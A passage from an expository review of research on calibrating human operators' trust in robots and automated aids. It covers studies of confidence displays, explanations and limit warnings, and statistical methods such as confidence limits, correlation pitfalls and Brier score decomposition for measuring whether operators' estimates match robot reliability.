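The number *b* raises or lowers all of a person's estimates, and *w* determines how much they change with the stated confidence. An error in *b* therefore mostly affects perceptual accuracy, and an error in *w* mostly affects specificity. At the start, *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* averaged 0.69, so a typical person took a stated 50 per cent to mean about 65 per cent and a stated 90 to mean 89. By the end, people with the overconfident aid had values of about −1.9 and 2.8. They took 90 per cent to mean 99 and 50 to mean only 13, which was much closer to the truth because that aid was almost never right when its stated confidence was 50 per cent.

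People who learned the reversed relationship reached a *w* of −2.15, while those who failed to learn it ended at about zero. Those who failed had stopped believing that high confidence meant a correct answer but had not realised that it meant a wrong one, so they gave much the same estimate every time.

An operator of a real robot would find this harder. The participants judged 50 cases in about nine minutes and always found out whether they were right. A delivery robot might take a week to produce 50 outcomes, and the operator learns nothing about the robot's confidence from trips where he takes over. The participants also had no useful opinion of their own about the dots, whereas an operator can sometimes see that the corridor ahead is empty.

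### Giving reasons

A confidence figure may alert an operator to a problem without identifying it. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) compared such figures with reports of what a robot's sensors had detected. It analysed results from 140 people who each carried out three online missions with a simulated robot, searching eight buildings in a town each time. The robot scanned each building and called it safe or dangerous, then the participant decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on or take off, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and meant searching the whole town again.

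Some participants had a robot that was always right. Others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so the robot reported that the building was safe. Its other sensors worked normally. The robots gave either no explanation, a confidence figure such as 78 per cent, or a list of observations, such as that the camera had detected no gunmen and the microphone had picked up a friendly conversation.

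With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference to anything Wang and colleagues measured. With the faulty one, they made a large difference:

| Explanation from faulty robot | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Observations | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |

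The faulty robot was wrong about 16.7 per cent of the time, so always following it would have given the correct decision about 83 per cent of the time. People without explanations did worse than that, but people with explanations did better, so they must have rejected the robot's wrong advice more readily than its right advice.

We can estimate how well they did this from the published averages. Let *f* be the share of advice that people followed, *k* the share of decisions that were correct and *e* the share of advice that was wrong. Since there were only two choices, a decision was correct if the person followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. It follows that

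share of cases in which people followed right advice = (*f* + *k* − *e*) ÷ 2

For the confidence group, this is (0.846 + 0.919 − 0.167) ÷ 2, or about 0.80. The robot was correct in 0.833 of cases, so people rejected about 4 per cent of its correct advice. The same method gives the other figures.

| Explanation from faulty robot | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
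| None | 43% | 22% | 0.6 |
| Confidence | 72% | 4% | 2.3 |
| Observations | 66% | 9% | 1.8 |

These are estimates, because they assume that all three groups received wrong advice equally often. People who died and searched the town again may have received a different share. Still, the differences are large. People with explanations rejected more of the wrong advice and less of the good advice, whereas general caution would have made them reject more of both.

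Participants who saw confidence figures also reported understanding the robot's decisions much better than those who saw nothing, although they could not learn from the figures how the robot made those decisions. Wang and colleagues find this worrying because these participants had no way of knowing that the camera was at fault. The researchers acknowledge that they measured understanding only by asking participants how well they understood.

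An operator who knows that the robot's camera is broken can predict that the robot will miss gunmen but still detect chemicals, even in a town it has never entered, whereas one who has learned only to reject low-confidence advice has to wait for the robot to show its confidence score. Wang and colleagues suggest asking participants to choose between a chemical protection suit and body armour, which would test whether they knew what kind of danger the robot was likely to miss.

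A robot's movements can also convey the reason for a failure. If a robot arm reaches for a cup that is too heavy and then simply stops, someone watching may not know whether the cup was too heavy or the software had crashed. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, had a simulated robot keep its hand on the cup and lift its elbow, as if straining. Their method chooses movements for the elbow, shoulder and base that resemble the movement the hand cannot make. The measure of resemblance for each part is

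|*u*| × |*v*| × (cos θ)ᵏ

where *u* is the part's movement, *v* is the movement the hand would have made and θ is the angle between them. A larger *k* gives more weight to direction. The researchers used *k* = 3 for all five tasks in their user studies, so a movement 60 degrees off course counts only an eighth as much as one of the same length in the right direction.

In the main study, 120 people watched videos of the robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the expressive movements and half saw the robot repeat the failed action. When they ranked four possible goals, 95 per cent of those who saw the expressive movements put the correct goal first, compared with 60 per cent of those who saw the repeated action. Both groups also ranked five possible causes of the failure, and the correct cause had an average rank of 2.0 among those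 who saw the expressive movements and 3.0 among the others.

Knowing why a robot failed could make an operator's estimates more specific. If he thinks the arm's software crashed, he may expect trouble with every task, but if he knows the cup was too heavy, he can lower his estimate for heavy objects only. Kwon and colleagues hoped that knowing the cause would help people generalise more accurately, but they did not test this. They could have asked participants how likely the robot was to lift a lighter cup. Their method also works only when the robot cannot move its hand as the task requires. A robot that fails to recognise a cup has no comparable movement to make.

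The supervisor of a distant robot may see it only as a dot on a map, so gestures are no use. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) proposes a conversational assistant called MIRIAM for people who supervise drones, ground robots and underwater vehicles on offshore energy platforms. Operators can type or speak questions, and the assistant sends them updates, alerts and explanations. They can ask about conditions when they need to, and MIRIAM can explain, for example, that a robot with a low battery or no camera cannot inspect an area.

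The proposal cites a 2018 study rather than reporting a new experiment. In that study, the assistant's explanations "marginally improved" operators' mental models of what the vehicles were doing and how they worked. Participants rated statements about their understanding before and after an explanation, so the ratings again measured how well they thought they understood. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues also suggest that conversation could help researchers evaluate mental models. For example, an operator who asks why a robot without a camera has not started its inspection reveals a false belief that a rating scale would not record.

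### Warnings about limits

Telling people that a system has limits does little to make their judgements more specific unless they can recognise those limits when they meet them. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking 418 people in the United Kingdom to judge the output of a system for detecting skin cancer, which was also a decision aid rather than a robot. For each of 15 pictures of skin lesions, participants saw a score for how likely the lesion was to be a melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy.

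Before rating individual cases, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the system's output, even though the lesion was the same. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both, and one group saw no examples. The warning about altered pictures affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the system's performance, but the effect was small and appeared in only some comparisons. The experimental conditions accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in how closely they matched. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no reliable effect.

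The warning may have had so little effect because participants could not apply it. They learned that the system was sensitive to small changes in a picture, but not which of the 15 pictures it had got wrong. A better test of specificity would have been to warn participants that predictions were poor for blurred pictures and then show them some blurred pictures.

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Their participants judged skin lesions without seeing the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned rapidly, but they found out after every trial whether the aid had been right.

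Participants saw one of five sets of pictures, and the set mattered much more than the warning. It accounted for about a third of the variation in how well their case ratings matched the system's performance. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were, but the same result could occur if nobody noticed. If everyone estimated 70 per cent whatever they saw, and the system was right 70 per cent of the time on one set and 50 per cent on another, people with the first set would have no error and people with the second would be 20 points too high. The set would then explain all of the variation in accuracy. In the study, the set accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves.

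Warnings can also come when a limit is near. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, had 40 drivers use partial automation in a simulator over three weeks. The automation kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance, but parts of it could cut out in sharp bends, traffic jams and fog, or where lane markings had worn away. All the drivers first read a tutorial about these situations. Half then drove with an ordinary display. The other half had a cloud on the instrument panel that grew and turned from yellow to red as a limit approached, and a message gave the cause. Sounds and movements of the steering wheel also alerted these drivers when the automation cut out.

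The drivers with warnings scored higher than those without on two of twelve statements about the system. On a scale where 10 means a perfectly accurate belief, they averaged 6.2 rather than 4.3 on whether it could handle any bend, and 3.8 rather than 2.0 on whether it could always brake enough for the car ahead. Even the drivers with warnings leaned towards the wrong answer about braking. If the twelve tests were independent, two or more such differences would arise by chance about one time in eight.

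The drivers' knowledge and their driving did not improve in the same situations. The warnings made no significant difference to driving in bends or traffic jams, where the drivers had learned something. In fog, where they had not, drivers with warnings stayed about 30 centimetres from the centre of the lane after the automation cut out, compared with 43 centimetres for the others. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers in fog responded to the cloud at the edge of their vision without reading the message. The cloud may have helped them at that moment without teaching them anything about fog.

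### More trust, more work

Extra information could leave operators busier and more trusting without making them better at recognising when a robot will fail. Some evidence from the driving experiment supports this objection. Between the first and last drives, trust rose by a median of one point out of ten for people who received warnings and not at all for the others, although both groups had the same automation. People who received warnings also reported a higher workload (21.6 out of 60, compared with 16.2), but both figures are low and workload fell with practice.

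Kwon and colleagues' participants found the expressive robot more trustworthy than the one that only repeated its failures, although neither robot completed any task in the videos. If people took a sympathetic gesture as a sign of competence, their overall estimate could become less accurate even while the gesture helped them see what had gone wrong.

In Wang and colleagues' study, people who saw a faulty robot's confidence figures caught most of its errors, yet their average trust in it was 6.15, almost the same as the 6.18 for a perfect robot that also gave confidence figures. Without explanations, the gap between the two robots had been about two points. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more with explanations because it was more useful to them. It was wrong one time in six, but someone who can usually tell when it is wrong can still work well with it. A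 researcher who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that explanations stopped people from noticing the fault.

Better performance alone would not have answered the objection. If a robot is usually correct and an operator follows its advice at random, a reassuring display that persuades him to follow it more often will make him right more often, even though he still cannot tell good advice from bad. Researchers therefore need to count rejections of correct and incorrect advice separately. This is why the estimates from Wang and colleagues' averages are more convincing than the rise in successful missions.

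An operator with several robots can still be overloaded, because he cannot study a confidence figure or a list of sensor readings for each one. One solution is to prompt him only when his trust seems wrong. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, point out that many researchers have studied continuous displays, but few have studied how to detect and correct poor calibration. They propose detecting it from people's behaviour. In a 2020 experiment, every kind of prompt they tried improved calibration compared with no prompt.

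In the hospital, such a system might alert the operator only when a robot's chance of success has fallen below the point where he should take over and he hasn't done so. If that happened on 10 of the day's 200 trips, he would get 10 alerts instead of 200 changing figures. The system would need a good estimate of the robot's chances, since people followed even random reports in Conlon and colleagues' experiment. To test whether the alerts had also taught him which trips are difficult, researchers could switch them off for a day and ask him to estimate the robot's chances before each trip.

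## What can make these measurements misleading?

Checking an operator's estimates requires figures for how the robot actually performs, but most research on trust has used a weaker comparison. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers in which researchers tried to match people's trust to what an automated system could do. Most often, those researchers compared trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one.

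### Comparing a better system with a worse one

Suppose people rate their trust at 80 out of 100 for a system that is 95 per cent reliable, and at 70 for one that is 60 per cent reliable. They trust the more reliable system more, so by the usual test their trust is well calibrated. But if we read the ratings as percentages, they underestimate the first system by 15 points and overestimate the second by 10. Ratings of 40 and 20 would also pass the test. As Wischnewski and colleagues point out, this comparison shows which system people trust more, but not whether they trust either one too much.

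Some of the surveyed studies found that people over-trusted unreliable systems and under-trusted reliable ones. Similarly, Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, found that people were overconfident in their own difficult judgements and underconfident in easy ones. A researcher who tests only an unreliable robot might therefore conclude that operators overestimate robots in general, so experiments should include several levels of reliability.

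An absolute measure would also help. *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system for trust in AI, subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust, and reports over-trust or under-trust when the gap exceeds a threshold. The designer chooses the threshold, so a gap of 8 points counts as over-trust if the threshold is 5 but as good calibration if it is 10. The subtraction also assumes that the two estimates share a scale. Wischnewski and colleagues doubt that this is possible for trust, so the subtraction is better suited to estimates of reliability.

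The weaker methods remain common. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test whether trust is appropriate by varying a system's trustworthiness and recording how much people rely on it. Ventura and colleagues note that many studies still measure trust with a single general rating.

The survey also shows how little we know about people at work. It covers 40 online studies and 61 laboratory studies, but no field studies. Only eight of the laboratory studies set out to recruit experts, while 29 recruited students. One person selected most of the papers, after three people had largely agreed on a sample, so the survey may have missed a few. Its criteria also exclude research such as Balfe and colleagues' study of railway signallers, which measured the signallers' trust but not the automation's capability.

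### How many trials are enough?

Researchers know the reliability of a scripted decision aid, but they have to estimate a real robot's from a limited number of attempts. If a robot's true success rate is 90 per cent, the standard error of the rate observed in 20 trials is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20), or about 6.7 percentage points, so an observed rate of 85 or 95 per cent would be unremarkable.

A robot with a long-run success rate of 90 per cent will succeed in all 20 of 20 trials about one time in eight. An operator who watches such a run and estimates the robot's reliability at 100 per cent is right about the trials he saw but overestimates the long-run rate by 10 percentage points. Comparing his estimate with the 20 trials tests how well he observed and remembered them, while comparing it with the long-run rate tests whether he has a sound basis for relying on the robot. Researchers should record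 what each operator saw so that they can make both comparisons.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive what a run without failures can rule out. They were writing about side effects in small medical trials, but the calculation is the same for robots. If the true failure rate is *u*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *u* gives the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

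*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a robot completes 20 trials without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate is 13.9 per cent, so it could still fail about one time in seven. At the same confidence level, it takes 59 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent, and 299 to rule out one above 1 per cent.

Operators may base their beliefs on even fewer observations. In experiments where people can try each option as often as they like before choosing, they try each one only about 5 to 10 times, according to *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*. After ten trips with a robot that is 90 per cent reliable, about a third of operators would have seen no failures.

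Many published success rates for robots rest on equally few trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test of general-purpose robots, ran each task ten times. With ten runs, according to the paper, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 19 points either side of a success rate near 90 per cent. It recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about single tasks, which narrows the interval to about 6 points either side. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent takes about 356 trials of each robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes another research team's warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

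The same noise can make a knowledgeable operator appear to lack situational specificity. Suppose an operator knows that the hospital's delivery robot is 82 per cent reliable by day and 98 per cent reliable at night, and researchers compare his estimates with the results of 20 trips in each situation. His true mean squared error is zero, but sampling error will make the measured value about 0.0042 on average. Someone who estimates 90 per cent for both situations has a true error of 0.0064, so sampling error alone produces about two-thirds as much. With 100 trips in each situation, the average error from sampling falls to about 0.0008.

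Researchers can also correct for sampling error. If *p* is the observed success rate in *n* trials, *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* − 1) estimates how much sampling adds to the squared error in that situation, and researchers can subtract this estimate from the squared error. The correction assumes independent trials, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a period of continuous running. Researchers learn little about the robot's work in general from a hundred trips on one quiet afternoon, so they should spread the trials over many days.

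### Who decides what counts as a situation?

An operator's score for situational specificity depends on how the researcher divides the robot's work. Suppose the hospital robot is 90 per cent reliable on every floor, because each floor has the same mix of day and night trips. An operator who answers 90 per cent every time makes no error if the researcher asks about floors, but misses a difference of 16 points if the researcher asks about day and night.

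Dividing the situations more finely can also reveal gaps in an operator's knowledge that a coarser division would miss. Suppose the robot succeeds on 70 per cent of day trips during visiting hours and 94 per cent of those outside them, with half of the day trips in each period. The operator who knew the day and night figures exactly would still estimate 82 per cent for both parts of the day. His mean squared error would rise from zero to 0.0072, although neither his knowledge nor the robot's performance had changed.

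Researchers cannot solve this by dividing the work into more and more situations. If they split 200 trials evenly among four situations, the standard error at 90 per cent reliability is about 4 percentage points in each, but with 20 situations it is about 9. If every trip were its own situation, each success rate would be either 0 or 100 per cent, and nobody could be expected to know which.

When a robot does many tasks, dividing them into groups is harder because people can disagree about which tasks belong together. Sheidlower and colleagues tried pairing their kitchen tasks by how similar the descriptions were and by asking language models, then chose human coders as the most consistent method. But consistent coders may still group tasks by features that make no difference to the robot. Grouping also affects what counts as a large sample. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that,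 for claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters rather than the number of attempts. A hundred attempts to lift one new cup give a good estimate of the success rate for that cup, but not for new objects in general.

The questions can reveal the answers. An operator who has never thought about visiting hours may guess that they matter when a researcher asks about them. To reduce this risk, researchers can first ask operators to describe in their own words when they expect trouble, and can include conditions that make no difference to the robot, as the driving questionnaires did with invented limits. Researchers should also choose the situations before they see any estimates, weight them by their share of the work, and report whether another reasonable way of dividing the work into situations would change the ranking of operators.

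Some researchers summarise calibration with a correlation between trust and capability. Wischnewski and colleagues prefer this to comparing two groups, but when we apply it across situations, it misses any error that is the same in all of them. Operator C's estimates in the paved-ground example were 25 points too low on both kinds of ground, so he never used the robot. The estimates still have a correlation of 1 with the true figures, because shifting every estimate by the same amount does not change the correlation.

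A correlation also ignores the size of the differences. If a robot is 60, 75 and 90 per cent reliable in three places, an operator who estimates 88, 89 and 90 per cent still gets a correlation of 1. With only two situations, any operator whose estimates differ gets 1 or −1. Researchers who report a correlation should therefore also report the average signed error and the spread of both the estimates and the robot's actual reliability.

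### What does a takeover reveal?

Researchers who distrust ratings often turn to behaviour. Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers that compared what people did with what they ideally should have done. In one, by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images, and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images participants should hand over. In one condition, handing over 18 counted as over-trust and 10 as under-trust. But as Wischnewski and colleagues note, a participant might hand over more images to save work.

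An operator's confidence in his own skill also affects whether he uses automation. Balfe and colleagues describe research with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people used unreliable automation during faults because they could not manage the plant by hand. They also say that an overloaded operator is more likely to stop using automation whose errors cause him further problems. The operator's estimate of the automation's reliability could be the same in both cases.

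Beliefs and choices can err in opposite directions. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* reviews evidence that people who learn from experience tend to overestimate how often rare events happen, yet give them too little weight when they choose. An operator might say that a robot fails on 5 per cent of trips when it fails on 2 per cent, and still leave it alone as if it never failed. In the experiment in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people underweighted rare events less when the outcome was also extreme. Takeovers might therefore reflect the risk of a rare collision better than the risk of a rare delay, even if the operator estimated both equally well.

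Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured trust and behaviour in the same 80 people. They used the task with blue and orange squares from Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment, but participants answered before seeing the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. They counted how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. As in the earlier experiment, the aid's reliability rose in one group and fell in the other. Switching changed in opposite directions in the two groups, but trust did not change significantly in either.

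Participants' switching may not reflect an accurate belief that the ratings missed. The change within each group was small and not significant by itself, and switching could track the aid's reliability even if participants had no belief about it. A perfect aid disagrees with a participant only when he is wrong. If he tends to be less sure of his wrong answers, he will switch more often in blocks with a perfect aid even if his opinion of the aid stays the same. Researchers could check this by asking how confident he is in each first answer.

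*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores reliance on AI advice by how much people's mistakes worsen their results. It calculates two benchmarks for each person. The first is the best result anyone could achieve with the available information, and the second is the best result anyone could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as that person did. The gap between the benchmarks is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between the second benchmark and the person's actual result is the loss from relying on the AI in the wrong cases.

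The same arithmetic applies to takeovers in the paved-ground example, where the best possible result is 86 per cent of the work. Operator D takes over on paved ground, leaves the robot alone in vegetation and achieves 64 per cent. He gives the robot 20 per cent of the work, and the best possible result with that share is 74 per cent, achieved by using the robot only on paved ground. D therefore loses 12 points by relying on the robot too little and 10 by relying on it in the wrong places.

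Operator A estimates 80 per cent everywhere, never takes over and achieves 80 per cent. The method attributes his whole loss of 6 points to relying too much, and none of it to relying in the wrong places, although his overall estimate is exactly right. The score correctly describes how much his behaviour reduced performance, but a researcher who treated it as a measure of belief would wrongly conclude that he overestimates the robot.

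### Scoring predictions one at a time

An operator can instead give the probability of success before each attempt. The researcher then does not have to name the situations, because the operator applies whatever distinctions he knows. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) over all attempts. Lower scores are better. If an operator says 80 per cent, that attempt scores 0.04 if the robot succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

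Baranski and Petrusic set out a division of the score that Murphy published in 1973. It groups together all the attempts for which a person stated the same probability. Let *w* be a group's share of the attempts, *f* the probability stated for it, *o* the proportion of its attempts that succeeded, and *q* the proportion that succeeded overall. Then

Brier score = *q*(1 − *q*) + calibration − resolution

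calibration = sum of *w*(*f* − *o*)²

resolution = sum of *w*(*o* − *q*)²

The first term depends only on the robot. Calibration here is narrower than the general match between trust and capability. It measures error, so zero is best. Resolution measures how much success rates differ between the groups the person sorted the attempts into, and higher is better. Unlike Lee and See's resolution, it does not depend on how far apart the stated probabilities are.

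Suppose the operators in the paved-ground example predict 100 attempts. The robot succeeds in 72 of 80 on paved ground and 8 of 20 in vegetation, so *q* is 0.8 and the first term is 0.16.

| Operator | Stated, paved | Stated, vegetation | Calibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 80% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| C | 65% | 15% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.1825 |
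| D | 65% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Someone who stated the true rates of 90 and 40 per cent would still score 0.12, because the outcome of any single attempt is uncertain. Each operator's excess over 0.12 is his mean squared error across the two kinds of ground. The Brier score therefore measures the same total error as before, but Murphy's division splits it differently. Operator A is perfectly calibrated because 80 per cent of the attempts in his single group succeeded, so all of his error appears as a lack of resolution.

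Operator D has the pattern backwards, yet his resolution is as good as B's because he sorts the attempts into two groups with very different success rates. Someone who knew his habits could turn his predictions into good ones by relabelling them. *Beyond Accuracy* makes a related point about AI systems. Engineers can often fix a system's calibration afterwards with a mathematical adjustment, but they usually have to change the system itself to make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nobody relabels an operator's beliefs before he acts on them, so researchers also need to check that success becomes more common as the stated probability rises.

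The score also depends on how much the robot's outcomes vary. Resolution cannot exceed the first term, which is 0.16 for this robot but about 0.02 for one that succeeds 98 per cent of the time. An operator who said 98 per cent before every attempt by the better robot would have a far lower Brier score than B, even if he knew nothing about when it fails. Dividing resolution by the first term, as Baranski and Petrusic describe, makes comparisons between robots fairer. B's resolution of 0.04 is 25 per cent of the maximum.

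Small groups can also inflate resolution. If an operator states a different probability for every attempt, each group contains one outcome, and resolution reaches its maximum even if the predictions are poor. Researchers can prevent this by offering a few fixed answers, such as 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and collecting many predictions for each.

Researchers should also withhold the outcomes until the test is over. In Baranski and Petrusic's experiments, telling people after each difficult judgement whether they had been right improved their resolution but had no effect on their calibration. Those people were judging their own answers rather than a machine's, but feedback could similarly teach operators to tell situations apart during a test meant to measure whether they already can.

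### An experiment that measures both

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by recording the hospital robot on several hundred trips over many weeks and choosing four situations from its logs, such as empty corridors, crowded corridors, the lobby and the lift. With 200 trips in each situation, the standard error at 90 per cent reliability would be about 2 percentage points. Professional supervisors of such robots would watch some of the recordings, and the researchers would keep the rest for testing.

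To measure perceptual accuracy, researchers would first ask each operator how many trips in 100 the robot completes unaided, given its usual mix of work. To measure situational specificity, they would then ask the same question about each situation, and about one or two conditions that don't affect how many trips it completes. Asking for the overall figure first prevents operators from working it out from their other answers.

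Next, the operators would watch recordings they had not seen, each paused before the outcome is clear, and state the probability that the robot will finish without help. These predictions give a Brier score. They also test whether operators can recognise a situation on the screen, which a question doesn't test if it names the situation.

Finally, for further recordings, operators would choose between receiving 10 points if the robot succeeds and receiving a fixed number of points for handing the trip to someone else. If the fixed number is 7, an operator who wants the highest average score should back the robot only if he thinks it has more than a 70 per cent chance of success. Varying the fixed number from 4 to 9 would show roughly how likely he thinks success is. He does no driving in either case, so workload and confidence in his own skill should have little effect on his choice. Some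 people will take guaranteed points even when the gamble is better on average, so a few choices should replace the robot with a lottery whose odds are known.

An operator could do well on some of the three parts and poorly on others, and the differences could be informative. An operator whose estimates are good but whose predictions are poor may know that the robot performs poorly in crowds but not notice a crowd forming. One whose predictions are good but whose estimates are poor may recognise trouble but be unable to quantify it. If an operator's estimates and predictions are both good but his choices are still poor, teaching him more about the robot is unlikely to help, and the researchers should look at how he weighs the payoffs.
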